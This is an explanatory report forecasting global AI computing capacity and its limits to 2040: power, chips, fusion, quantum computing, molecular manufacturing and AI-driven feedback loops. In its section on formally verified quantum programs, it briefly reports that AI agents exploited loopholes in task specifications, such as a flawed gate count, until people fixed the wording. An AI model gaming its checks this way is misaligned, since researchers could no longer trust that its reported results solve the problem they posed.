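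Later assessments were no more confident. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, found in 2015 that experts disagreed about the best approach. Drexler and Jones, who disagreed on other questions, both preferred to start from soft materials like those in cells, while Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, was more enthusiastic about hard materials like diamond. Open Philanthropy said it was "highly uncertain" about Drexler's route. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, a sceptical investigation from 2023, warns that the obstacles at this scale may be insurmountable in practice.

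The most detailed plan comes from supporters of the technology. *Nanofactory Roadmap*, by Freitas and Merkle, lists three reports that the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing released in 2025, although they date from 2008, 2009 and 2010. One is a research proposal for a complete nanofactory programme, and the other two survey the equipment it would need. Next Big Future's *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* connects the reports with CBN's recent work, but infers some of the company's progress from patents and public statements.

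Freitas estimates on the Lifeboat Foundation's website that a simple desktop nanofactory would arrive in year 16 of a programme costing about $900 million. Annual spending would be $1–5 million for the first five years, $20–50 million for the next six, and about $100 million after that. Freitas adds that the project could easily take twice as long and cost ten times as much.

Supporters have been too optimistic about dates before. The Nanofactory Collaboration suggests on its website that complex medical nanorobots might be possible "by the 2020s", but none exists. This is only weak evidence against the technology, because the group's work was worth between $0.2 million and $0.8 million a year from 2001 to 2010, less than even the first stage of the plan requires.

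The plan's key early milestone is placing carbon at a chosen spot on diamond. CBN has done this on silicon, a similar but easier starting point. If its 2026 results count as the end of year five, the first desktop factory would come in 2037 on Freitas's schedule, or 2048 at half the pace. Both dates assume someone soon starts spending tens of millions of dollars a year on the remaining steps. The first factory would still have to make computers that beat the ordinary chips of its day.

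## How AI could speed up research in these fields

Freitas's schedule for a desktop factory, like most of the dates given so far, assumes that research will continue at about the pace people can manage. AI could shorten that schedule. Better AI might speed up work on reactors, quantum computers and chips, and the results might supply more compute. The extra compute might then produce better AI, which would speed up the research again.

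This loop sustains itself only if four things are true:

1. AI raises the rate of discovery.
2. A lack of discoveries is what holds the field back.
3. Industry can build the results quickly.
4. The added compute improves AI enough to start another round at least as large.

The last condition can be written as a formula. Suppose that a 1% increase in compute leads, after one trip round the loop, to a further increase of g%. If g is below 1:

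total gain = first gain ÷ (1 − g)

If g is 0.2, each gain is a fifth of the one before, so a first gain of 10% eventually becomes 12.5%. If g is above 1, each gain is larger than the last, and growth accelerates until something else limits it. The length of a round matters too. If it takes five years to turn a discovery into compute, the first extra 2% arrives five years after the initial 10%.

### How much time AI saves scientists

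*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. The scientists said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. Doing 40 hours of work in 33 is a speed-up of about 1.2 times.

That may overstate the benefit, because AI's output needs checking. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the saved time on checks. If that checking time is subtracted from the seven hours, the speed-up for these scientists falls below 1.15. Hall adds that the study recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

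Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed usage records, which don't depend on anyone's memory, from 207,000 research sessions. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that writing takes up 16% of research time but 32% of sessions with the Claude chatbot, while gathering data takes up 28.6% of research time but only 11.5% of sessions. Very few sessions involve the fifth of tasks least suited to AI, which includes most physical work.

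These shares give a rough limit on the speed-up. If AI did everything except data gathering instantly, research would go 1 ÷ 0.286 ≈ 3.5 times as fast. If AI doubled the speed of everything except data gathering, research would go about 1.6 times as fast. The limit differs by field, since some data gathering is digital. In Anthropic's economic model, output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with current AI and rises 15- or 16-fold if AI automates every non-physical step. The study presents these as scenarios based on assumptions. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

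In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 98% of the academics they surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. But these academics had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and more than half of the average user's scientific messages were about reading and writing.

In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT posted a paper reporting that AI had greatly increased the number of materials discovered at a large company. MIT has since said it has no confidence in the paper's data, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). Any forecast that uses the paper therefore needs another source.

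### When testing becomes the bottleneck

Saving time on analysis helps less if experiments are already the slowest part of the research. About 44% of the scientists in the Google and MIT survey said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. While 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, about 25% said it had shrunk.

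A backlog can grow even when discovery hasn't stalled. If a laboratory tests twice as many ideas as before while AI proposes four times as many, its backlog grows. Picking the best ideas from a longer list can also make each experiment more valuable. But the survey suggests that faster idea generation alone will bring smaller and smaller gains. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that Codreanu draws much the same conclusion.

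AI can propose many more new materials than laboratories can test. In 2023 Google DeepMind used a neural network called GNoME to predict about 380,000 new stable crystals, of which outside laboratories had independently made 736. Robots could test more of them, but the Stanford researcher James Zou told Hall that existing systems can automate only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

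AI should help most where a computer can check the answer. It should therefore speed up work on quantum algorithms, which software can check in hours, much more than work on reactor designs, which can only be fully tested by building a reactor.

### Controlling and designing fusion machines

Plasma in a tokamak can become unstable within milliseconds, too fast for a human operator to react. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has run five machine-learning experiments on a tokamak in San Diego. Four of the models finish their calculations in under a millisecond, and the fifth takes 15 milliseconds.

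One experiment tried to prevent tearing modes, in which magnetic field lines break and rejoin in a way that lets heat escape. A model estimated the probability that a tear would form. If the probability passed 10%, one of the microwave beams that heat the plasma moved to a layer where tears can start. If the probability passed 20%, a second beam moved there too.

If two controllers send conflicting commands, the system sends none. It is also too slow for sudden vertical movements of the plasma, which can end a run in less than a millisecond. Another group has used AI to control these movements. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) reports that a controller trained by trial and error in simulation was about as accurate as a standard one while demanding less from the magnet coils. The team then ran it on the real machine. Both projects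 show that AI can control a plasma, but neither team measured how much closer this brings a power station.

AI is also contributing to theory and design. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors* that Google's Gemini 4 helped overturn a 59-year-old conjecture in a few hours. Antipov (2026) reports in *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками* that Nvidia and Google DeepMind are working on a "digital twin" of SPARC, a simulation that will learn from each pulse of the real machine. The twin could reduce the number of pulses wasted on bad settings, but SPARC hasn't made a plasma yet, so there are no pulses to learn from. AI also can't do much to speed up the remaining construction.

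### Decoding quantum errors and finding quantum algorithms

A quantum computer's decoder has to work out which errors have occurred quickly enough to keep up with the machine. *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaQubit 2, a neural network that Google trained on millions of simulated errors. At code distance 23, in simulations with less noise than today's chips have, it left about 7 errors per 100 billion rounds, which is accurate enough for the large calculations described earlier.

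This version takes up to 100 microseconds per round, which is fast enough for ions and neutral atoms but not for superconducting chips, which need about one microsecond. A smaller version is that fast at code distances up to 11, but it makes about twice as many errors as the full model. Its answers still take up to 500 microseconds to arrive. If every T gate had to wait that long after the previous one, the computer could perform only 2,000 T gates a second.

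*Rethink the Role of Neural Decoders in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) criticises most neural decoders for pursuing accuracy and neglecting speed. *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder* (2026), however, reports a feedback delay of 0.55 microseconds, including 0.12 for decoding, on a superconducting processor running a small code of distance 3. That is short enough to correct errors within each 1.25-microsecond round.

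The largest measured gains are in algorithms. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google specified each task in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They left blanks for the quantum circuit, its resource use (the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of T gates) and the proofs that both were correct. Teams of AI agents filled in the blanks and shared their results on a wiki, and a separate program checked every proof.

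| Calculation | Best earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine, a common subroutine | Over 1.1 × 10^8 | 3.7 × 10^5 | Over 290× |
| Energy loss of particles in fusion fuel | 5.4 × 10^15 | 4.6 × 10^14 | 11.8× |
| Light-driven reaction of one molecule | 5.0 × 10^15 | 6.1 × 10^14 | 8.2× |
| Energy levels of a drug-metabolising enzyme | 1.1 × 10^12 | 4.4 × 10^11 | 2.5× |

One project cut the number of T gates per run of the fusion calculation about ninefold, from 960 billion to 106 billion, without needing a quantum computer. Quantinuum's benchmark scores have doubled every 1.4 years, and at that pace a ninefold improvement in hardware would take about four and a half years.

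The agents also found loopholes, such as a flaw in how a specification counted certain gates, and people had to fix the wording. The proofs guarantee that a circuit meets its specification, but researchers still have to check that the specification describes the problem they care about.

Similar methods work on smaller pieces of a quantum program. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Algebraic T-Count Optimization* (2026) reports an AI-guided search that matched or beat the lowest listed number of T gates on every benchmark tested. In *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits*, Lahiri and Marquardt (2026) used a language model to write programs that generate error-resistant circuits, and used software to check each circuit exhaustively.

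### Designing chips and molecular tools

Google has used AI to arrange the blocks on several generations of its TPU chips. The company says the AI's layouts for Trillium, its 2024 chip, needed 6.2% less wiring than those of human experts. Shorter wires save energy, but the saving applies only to the blocks the AI placed. Some chip designers also dispute how much better the method is than good commercial software.

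In 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU and cut the training time of a Gemini model by 1%. It had also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. These gains took effect quickly, but chip sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate 0.7% is less than three days' growth.

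In molecular manufacturing, AI can screen reactions far faster than conventional calculations can. In 2025, Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released a collection of over 100 million calculations on molecules. Neural networks trained on such data can estimate energies and forces about 10,000 times faster than the method that produced it. Designers could use these networks to search for new tools and for ways to reload used ones.

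However, the network reproduces the errors of the calculations it learned from. In CBN's carbon experiments, the two competing bonds differed in strength by only 0.061 eV, and the calculation slightly favoured the wrong one. Chemists usually call a method accurate if it is within about 0.043 eV, so even a prediction that met this standard would have left the result in doubt. Researchers have to test each promising reaction under a microscope, and no public data show that AI has made this faster at CBN.

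### Simulating materials on a quantum computer

Quantum computers look unpromising for direct use in AI, but they could contribute indirectly by helping to find better catalysts, superconductors, batteries or fusion fuel capsules. Some of these might lead to more electricity or better chips.

Simulating electrons is hard for ordinary computers because the number of amplitudes in an exact description grows exponentially with the number of electrons. A quantum computer can store the electrons' state in its qubits. To find a molecule's energy, it prepares an approximation of that state, simulates how it changes over time, and reads the energy from how fast its phase rotates.

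Chemists need a very precise value for this energy because the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier. An error of 0.043 eV changes the predicted rate about fivefold at room temperature. Joonho Lee and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a quantum computer with four million physical qubits could calculate one energy for FeMoco, the nitrogen-fixing molecule, in under four days.

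The fusion calculation in the table above is much larger. When deuterium and tritium fuse, they release helium nuclei called alpha particles, which must give up enough energy to the surrounding fuel to keep the reaction going. Shirobokov and colleagues' method would simulate one alpha particle among 218 electrons and 216 protons on 4,338 logical qubits, and the full calculation takes 500 runs:

- T gates per run: 4.59 × 10^14 ÷ 4,338 ≈ 1.06 × 10^11.
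- One run at 10^4 T gates per second: about 123 days.
- All 500 runs: about 168 years.
- All 500 runs at 10^6 T gates per second: about 20 months.

Several machines could share the runs, but each run needs more than twice as many qubits as IBM's planned 2033 machine would have, and about a hundred times as many gates as it could perform. The enzyme calculation is much closer to being feasible, at fewer than 500 logical qubits and roughly a billion T gates, but its purpose is to predict how the body breaks down medicines.

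Methods for ordinary computers are also improving, although Shirobokov and colleagues point out that no classical method for the alpha particle problem is both efficient and systematically improvable. The usual approximation, density functional theory, tracks the overall density of electrons instead of every electron's state, and versions of it disagree about the enzyme. Other classical methods are more accurate. In January 2026 a team including Garnet Chan of Caltech estimated the energy of the standard FeMoco model to about the accuracy expected from quantum computers. Microsoft's Skala, from 2025, uses a neural network to make density functional theory more accurate with little extra computation.

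Neural networks need reliable examples to learn from, and a quantum computer might supply some for molecules where classical methods fail. This may be the best use of early quantum computers in materials research, because a few hundred accurate energy calculations could improve millions of predictions that take little compute.

Even after a successful simulation, much work would remain before it led to more computing power. Better data on alpha particles could improve the design of laser fusion targets, but it wouldn't make NIF's lasers more efficient. A room-temperature superconductor could save the roughly 5% of electricity that US power lines lose and carry more power along the same routes, if someone could make it cheaply in long lengths. The superconductors in SPARC's magnets belong to a family that physicists discovered in 1986, and CFS tested its first large magnet made from them in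 2021. Much of that time went on learning to make a brittle ceramic into flexible tape.

### Forethought's three feedback loops

In 2025 Forethought described three ways AI could speed up its own development. It expected the delay to be shortest for software and longest for chip production. The durations below are rough figures for the industry today.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
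| Software | Algorithms, training methods and data | Weeks to months to train and test a model |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing processes | Two to three years to design, make and install a new generation |
| Chip production | The number of factories and chips | Two to five years to build factories and their power supply |

Only the feedback loops involving chips increase the amount of computing power. The software loop gets more out of the same chips, so it could run without new power stations, quantum computers or molecular factories. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that the case for an acceleration is more robust than most people realise, but it assumes AI will become able to do a human researcher's job.

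Suppose AI can do that job and its software becomes twice as efficient. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. If doubling the research effort produces more than one further doubling of efficiency, progress accelerates. If it produces less than one, progress slows down unless someone adds more chips.

Critics reply that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up the historical growth in chip density took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But density doubled about 21 times over the period they studied, while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density. The figures don't separate the contribution of thinking from that of better laboratories and equipment, which AI can't multiply as easily.

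Software has a similar problem, because testing a new training method also takes compute. The developers Ostrovsky examined used most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend much of their time waiting for results. Supporters answer that better researchers would choose better experiments and learn more from small models. The main uncertainty about the software loop is probably how far small experiments can replace large ones.

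For chip technology, the time new designs take to reach data centres matters more than the limits of human ingenuity, at least until 2030. Suppose AI doubled the pace of efficiency gains at the start of 2027, from 35% a year to 82%, and new designs took two years to reach data centres. By the end of 2030, new chips would be 1.35² ≈ 1.8 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. The AI results published so far for chip layouts and circuits are much too small to support such a substantial gain.

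Chip production is harder to speed up by thinking alone. A new factory needs lithography machines, which print the circuits onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the most advanced ones. The chips also need electricity, and a new buyer waits about five years for a gas turbine to generate it. AI could find better factory layouts or help engineers get more from existing machines within months. To speed up the production of new machines and turbines, AI would have to direct many more workers or run capable robots, which people would first have to build in today's factories.

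## How to combine the estimates into a forecast

Lithography machines, memory and gas turbines all limit how many data centres can open, and every data centre needs all of them. Multiplying their growth rates together would therefore be a mistake. What counts in any year is the scarcest item, and efficiency then multiplies the result. For each year:

gigawatts added = the smallest amount that power, chips, memory or money allows

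compute added = gigawatts added × H100e per gigawatt at new sites

A forecaster can then give each quantity a low, middle and high path, and give unproved technologies a probability and a date as well. The results below are in H100e and assume that utilisation stays near its current level.

### Where the trend has to bend

If chip sales keep growing at the 2.5-fold yearly rate that You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, and efficiency at 1.4-fold, power grows about 1.8-fold a year. From 30 GW at the end of 2025:

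30 GW × (2.5 ÷ 1.4)^5 ≈ 550 GW at the end of 2030

That is roughly 15% of the world's average electricity output (14% of the IEA's forecast for 2030, 17% of consumption in 2025). If data centres drew 60–80% of their capacity, they would use 9–11% of the world's electricity in 2030. *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, 2026) reports that data centres of every kind used nearly 2% in 2025.

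Reaching 550 GW is physically possible, but the yearly additions soon become implausible. The costs below use New Carlisle's $32 billion per GW.

| Year | Added on trend | Total at year end | Cost of the year's additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 24 GW | 54 GW | $0.8 trillion |
| 2027 | 42 GW | 96 GW | $1.3 trillion |
| 2028 | 75 GW | 171 GW | $2.4 trillion |
| 2029 | 134 GW | 305 GW | $4.3 trillion |
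| 2030 | 240 GW | 545 GW | $7.7 trillion |

The figures for 2026 look about right, since the largest data centre companies alone plan to spend $715 billion. In 2027 the trend reaches the limit of about 30 GW a year set by the memory shortage. By 2028 it requires more new capacity than the 50–60 GW a year that the leading turbine makers can supply to all their customers. The total cost of $16.5 trillion is more than four times what the IEA expects the world to invest in data centres from 2026 to 2030.

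Chip factory capacity is another limit. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) put AI chips at perhaps 15% of chip factories' output. That leaves room for fewer than three doublings before most factories are making AI chips and further growth requires new factories. If silicon area grows about as fast as the power it draws, AI would reach that point by mid-2028. Growth therefore probably slows in 2027, and almost certainly by 2028.

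### Three paths to 2030

The calculation starts from the roughly 20 million H100e that, by a newer count from Epoch AI, manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Only 12 to 16 million of those were probably running by then. A new site gets about 0.85 million H100e from each gigawatt of total power, judging by Colossus 2 with 40% added for cooling and losses. On the middle path this figure rises by 35% a year, so the 16 GW added each year bring more compute every time:

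- 2026: 16 × 1.15 million ≈ 18 million H100e
- 2027: 16 × 1.55 million ≈ 25 million
- 2028: 16 × 2.09 million ≈ 33 million
- 2029: 16 × 2.82 million ≈ 45 million
- 2030: 16 × 3.81 million ≈ 61 million

Adding the original 20 million gives about 200 million. The value for 2027 is slightly conservative, because Nvidia's Rubin chips provide 1.6 to 2.0 million H100e per gigawatt under Epoch AI's overhead assumptions. The other paths use the ends of the 70–150 GW power range.

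| Path | Power, end of 2030 | Added each year | Efficiency growth at new sites | Compute, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70 GW | 8 GW | 20% | 80 million H100e |
| Middle | 110 GW | 16 GW | 35% | 200 million |
| High | 150 GW | 24 GW | 50% | 420 million |
| Trend continues | 550 GW | 24 GW, rising to 240 GW | 40% | 2 billion |

The efficiency rates are judgements. The 20% rate reflects the slow progress in 16-bit arithmetic, and the 50% rate is based on every generation bringing as large a gain as the best case for Rubin. The paths don't include the replacement of old chips. If operators replaced all their pre-2026 chips with 2030 models within the same 30 GW, the middle path would gain about 90 million H100e, but the new chips would also have to come from the limited supply.

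The low and high rows exaggerate the uncertainty if power and efficiency vary independently, because both would have to be low or both high to reach them. In that case, a forecaster can square the logarithm of each factor's range, add the squares and take the square root to get the logarithm of the combined range. Each range here is a factor of about 1.5 either way, so the combined range is a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.2, or about 120 to 350 million H100e. The true range is somewhat wider because power and efficiency aren't wholly independent: an investment boom would pay for both more sites and better chips.

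This year's sales so far fit the high path best. In November Epoch AI estimated the year's growth in 8-bit computing capacity at 2.6-fold, which would bring the stock to about 52 million H100e by the end of 2026, compared with 51 million on the high path, 38 million on the middle path and 28 million on the low path. The buildout would now have to almost stop for the low path to hold. Even on the high path, yearly additions never exceed those of 2026.

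Some forecasters expect less. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware* reports Gartner's forecast that AI servers will use 258 TWh in 2027. If the servers average 70% use and cooling and losses add 30%, that takes about 55 GW of capacity, almost exactly the middle path's figure. S&P Global (2026) reports that experts at a webinar expected power demand from all data centres to more than double between 2026 and 2030. On the middle path, AI's capacity grows 2.4-fold over those years.

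A reasonable central estimate is 250 million H100e at the end of 2030, with a likely range of 130 to 400 million. The central estimate is about 12 times the stock at the end of 2025, which implies growth of roughly 65% a year. It is above the middle path, a judgement based on sales in 2026.

The largest developers' compute could grow faster than the world total for a while. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading developers start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, sustaining fourfold growth would require more than doubling the industry's capital spending every year.

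If one developer had a quarter of 250 million H100e in 2030 and put a quarter of its share into a single training run, then a hundred days at 40% utilisation would give:

15.6 million × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 10^29 operations

This is 200 times the estimate for Grok 4. The run would need 4 to 8 GW, depending on the age of the chips.

### How published forecasts compare

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published the scenario AI 2027 with a detailed hardware forecast. In that forecast, *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean expected better chips to contribute a factor of 1.35 a year and higher production a factor of 1.65, with advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks.

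| End of year | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, compute | 18 million H100e | About 20 million |
| 2025, power | 15 GW | About 30 GW |
| 2026, compute | 40 million H100e | About 50 million, if growth holds |

Dean's compute forecast was good, though slightly low. Its power forecast was too low by half, mainly because it allowed 750 watts per H100e, while Epoch AI's totals imply 1,500.

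Dean expected a shortage of silicon wafers to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25 times a year after 2027. At that rate, the same efficiency gains would give about 660 million H100e in 2030. Those chips would need well over 200 GW at the middle path's efficiency, so a shortage of power or money would probably stop the growth first.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extrapolates trends and finds no single compelling reason for them to stop before 2030. It projects that installed computing capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year, which would take it from 20 million H100e to 1.3 billion. The largest training runs would use 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, or 5 × 10^29 operations if Grok 4 is the starting point. That is five times the result above. According to the report, compute per run can grow faster than total capacity because each run was using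 only about 2.5% of that capacity.

The starting value of a forecast matters as much as the growth rate. In *AI in 2030*, AI's energy demand grows 1.6-fold a year and reaches 1.2% of world electricity, an average of about 46 GW. This requires a starting point much lower than 30 GW, because 30 GW of capacity growing at the same rate for five years would become 315 GW.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, written for Open Philanthropy, forecast much slower growth. Its main hardware assumption was that the number of operations a dollar buys, about 10^17 in 2020, would double every two and a half years. It also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of US GDP. These assumptions give 4 × 10^26 operations for 2025, close to the figure for Grok 4. After that, they imply growth of 1.9-fold a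 year, which gives about 9 × 10^27 operations in 2030. That is less than a tenth of the result above, and New Carlisle's first sixteen buildings could already perform that many operations in about 200 days.

The best-known warning that growth would stop came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) examined the compute used to train record models, which had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11-fold a year. They calculated that if this trend continued, training a single model at cloud prices would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility by October 2022 and more than US GDP by 2026. By the end of 2025, training one would take every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, and perhaps already had.

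They were right about that trend. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations in 2020, and training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 in 2025, a 1,600-fold increase. Doubling every 3.4 months would have given an increase of about 200,000-fold. But they had also expected compute to stop being a main driver of progress, and growth of more than fourfold a year was still fast enough for it to remain one.

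Lohn and Musser's argument about cost held up better than their argument about engineering. They wrote that traffic between processors was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, when the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing model had used 4,480 chips. Within three years, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 much faster chips. Budgets also grew more than they expected. They thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend $13 billion on one model, and no public evidence shows that anyone has. But Anthropic's spending on all its compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate. They correctly judged that quantum computers would come too late to help.

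The 550 GW calculation has the same weakness as theirs. It shows that growth of 1.8 times a year has to end, but it doesn't show that growth will be slow afterwards.

### What added compute is worth

Bigger training runs may matter less than algorithmic progress, which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, believes has dominated the growth in capabilities, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

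The first sixteen buildings at New Carlisle could do that much in about two days, so Anthropic clearly needs its data centres for other work. Besides serving customers, it uses them to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research and development.

Models can become more capable without better pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives three older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, scores of 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, although their pretraining losses were almost identical.

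The largest models, Fable and Mythos, may well be exceptions that used more than 10^26, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on LessWrong.

A simple model puts a number on the value of research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

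With labour fixed, doubling compute multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37. A 12-fold increase, as in the central estimate for 2030, would roughly triple it. Small reactors, geothermal, fusion and orbital data centres could together add at most about 2% to the world's compute by 2030, which would speed up progress by less than 1%. The exponents are assumptions, and they apply only to software. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of AI progress, and more training compute and data for the rest.

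Some evidence suggests that inventing algorithms needs less compute than this formula implies. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them would have been possible with only eight H100s. However, the compute used for the more demanding innovations doubled every year. The catalogue also includes only ideas that worked, and developers need compute to test the ones that fail too.

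*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI research, by a year. Its example company uses 64% of its compute for this research before the limit. By Greenblatt's formula, a cut from 64% to 15% would roughly halve the rate of progress, so the two estimates are compatible.

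Compute also earns money by serving customers. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so there should be enough demand to keep new data centres busy. Redwood Research suggests that AI progress slows perhaps two to three years after compute growth does, so if compute growth slows in 2027, AI progress might not slow until 2029 or 2030.

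### From 2030 to 2040

Nearly every number beyond 2030 is a judgement. The table extends the three paths on the assumption that by 2040 the average chip in service is two years old.

| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in power, per year | 3% | 10% | 15% | Judgement |
| Growth in chip efficiency, per year | 10% | 20% | 35% | Judgement |
| Power capacity in 2040 | 94 GW | 285 GW | 610 GW | Calculated |
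| Compute in 2040 | 0.4 billion H100e | 5 billion | 40 billion | Calculated |

For the middle path:

285 GW × 3.8 million H100e per GW × 1.2^8 ≈ 4.7 billion H100e

If world electricity use grows 2.5% a year after 2030, 285 GW would be about 6% of average world use in 2040, and 610 GW about 12%. On the high path, the newest chips in 2040 would come within a factor of five of the typical efficiency ceiling for present transistors and reach the pessimistic end of the ceiling's range. Efficiency could hardly keep growing that fast for long after that without a new kind of chip. AI-assisted chip design is one reason to allow for the high path.

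The high result is a hundred times the low one, a much larger difference than the new energy sources could make up. The estimates below weight each source by its chance of reaching data centres on a useful scale by 2040. All the inputs are judgements, with capacities chosen from the ranges given earlier.

| Source | Chance by 2040 | Capacity if it succeeds | Expected capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small modular reactors | 80% | 5 GW | 4 GW |
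| Enhanced geothermal | 80% | 8 GW | 6.4 GW |
| Fusion | 25% | 3 GW | 0.8 GW |
| Orbital data centres | 20% | 8 GW | 1.6 GW |

The total is about 13 GW, or 5% of the middle path's 285 GW. Most of it should be counted as part of the 285 GW, because that much growth already requires new sources of electricity. It would raise the forecast above 285 GW only if power were still scarcer than chips and money.

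To include quantum computers, a forecaster has to estimate how much work they would take over. If there is a 10% chance that by 2040 they handle tasks that would otherwise use 2% of AI compute, the expected saving is 0.2%, far too small to show in the table. Any benefit from better materials would appear as faster growth in efficiency.

Molecular manufacturing needs different treatment. Giving each of its four premises a 70% chance made the whole argument 24% likely, with no date attached. If there is a one-in-ten chance that such success would come early enough to matter by 2040, the combined probability is about 2%. But suppose that success multiplied AI compute by 1,000:

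0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1,000 ≈ 21

The average forecast would be 21 times higher because it includes an outcome with a 2% probability. A planner choosing how many power stations to build should use the middle path rather than this average. Someone worried about sudden change should look at the 2% case directly. Both would learn more from seeing a first reloadable tool or a first self-made part than from refining the probability.

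### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count a gain twice. H100e figures already include the speed of 8-bit arithmetic, so adding another doubling for the switch from 16 bits inflates the total. Software gains are harder to separate from hardware gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that much of the measured improvement in algorithms may come from a few changes that help more at larger scale. If so, multiplying growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency counts part of the improvement twice.

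Rystad Energy's *The $750 billion buildout* (2026) forecasts that less than half of announced data centre capacity will be built. Contracted energy capacity can also overstate the power supplied. S&P Global reports that the largest data centre companies have contracted 135 GW of clean energy, but if all of it were solar power producing 20% of its capacity on average, as a panel in Texas does, it would supply an average of only 27 GW.

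Treating qubits as processors leads to even larger errors. If each of the billion gates that IBM plans for its 2033 machine counted as an ordinary operation, an H100 could do the same number in half a microsecond. The machine would be valuable only for the few problems that suit it, and no conversion rate between qubits and H100s can account for that.

A physical limit shows how much computing power AI could eventually have, but it is also easy to mistake for a schedule. In 2025 Forethought estimated how far each of its three feedback loops could go before reaching physical limits. For hardware, the limits can be very high. The Earth's surface absorbs about 90,000 terawatts of sunlight, and solar panels that captured 1% of it at 22% efficiency would supply about 6,600 times AI's 30 GW. Present transistors might become 900 times as efficient as New Carlisle's. Together, these gains would allow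 about six million times as much compute, but that limit doesn't determine how fast compute will grow. AI would reach it in 17 years if compute grew 2.5-fold a year, and in 46 years if it grew 1.4-fold.
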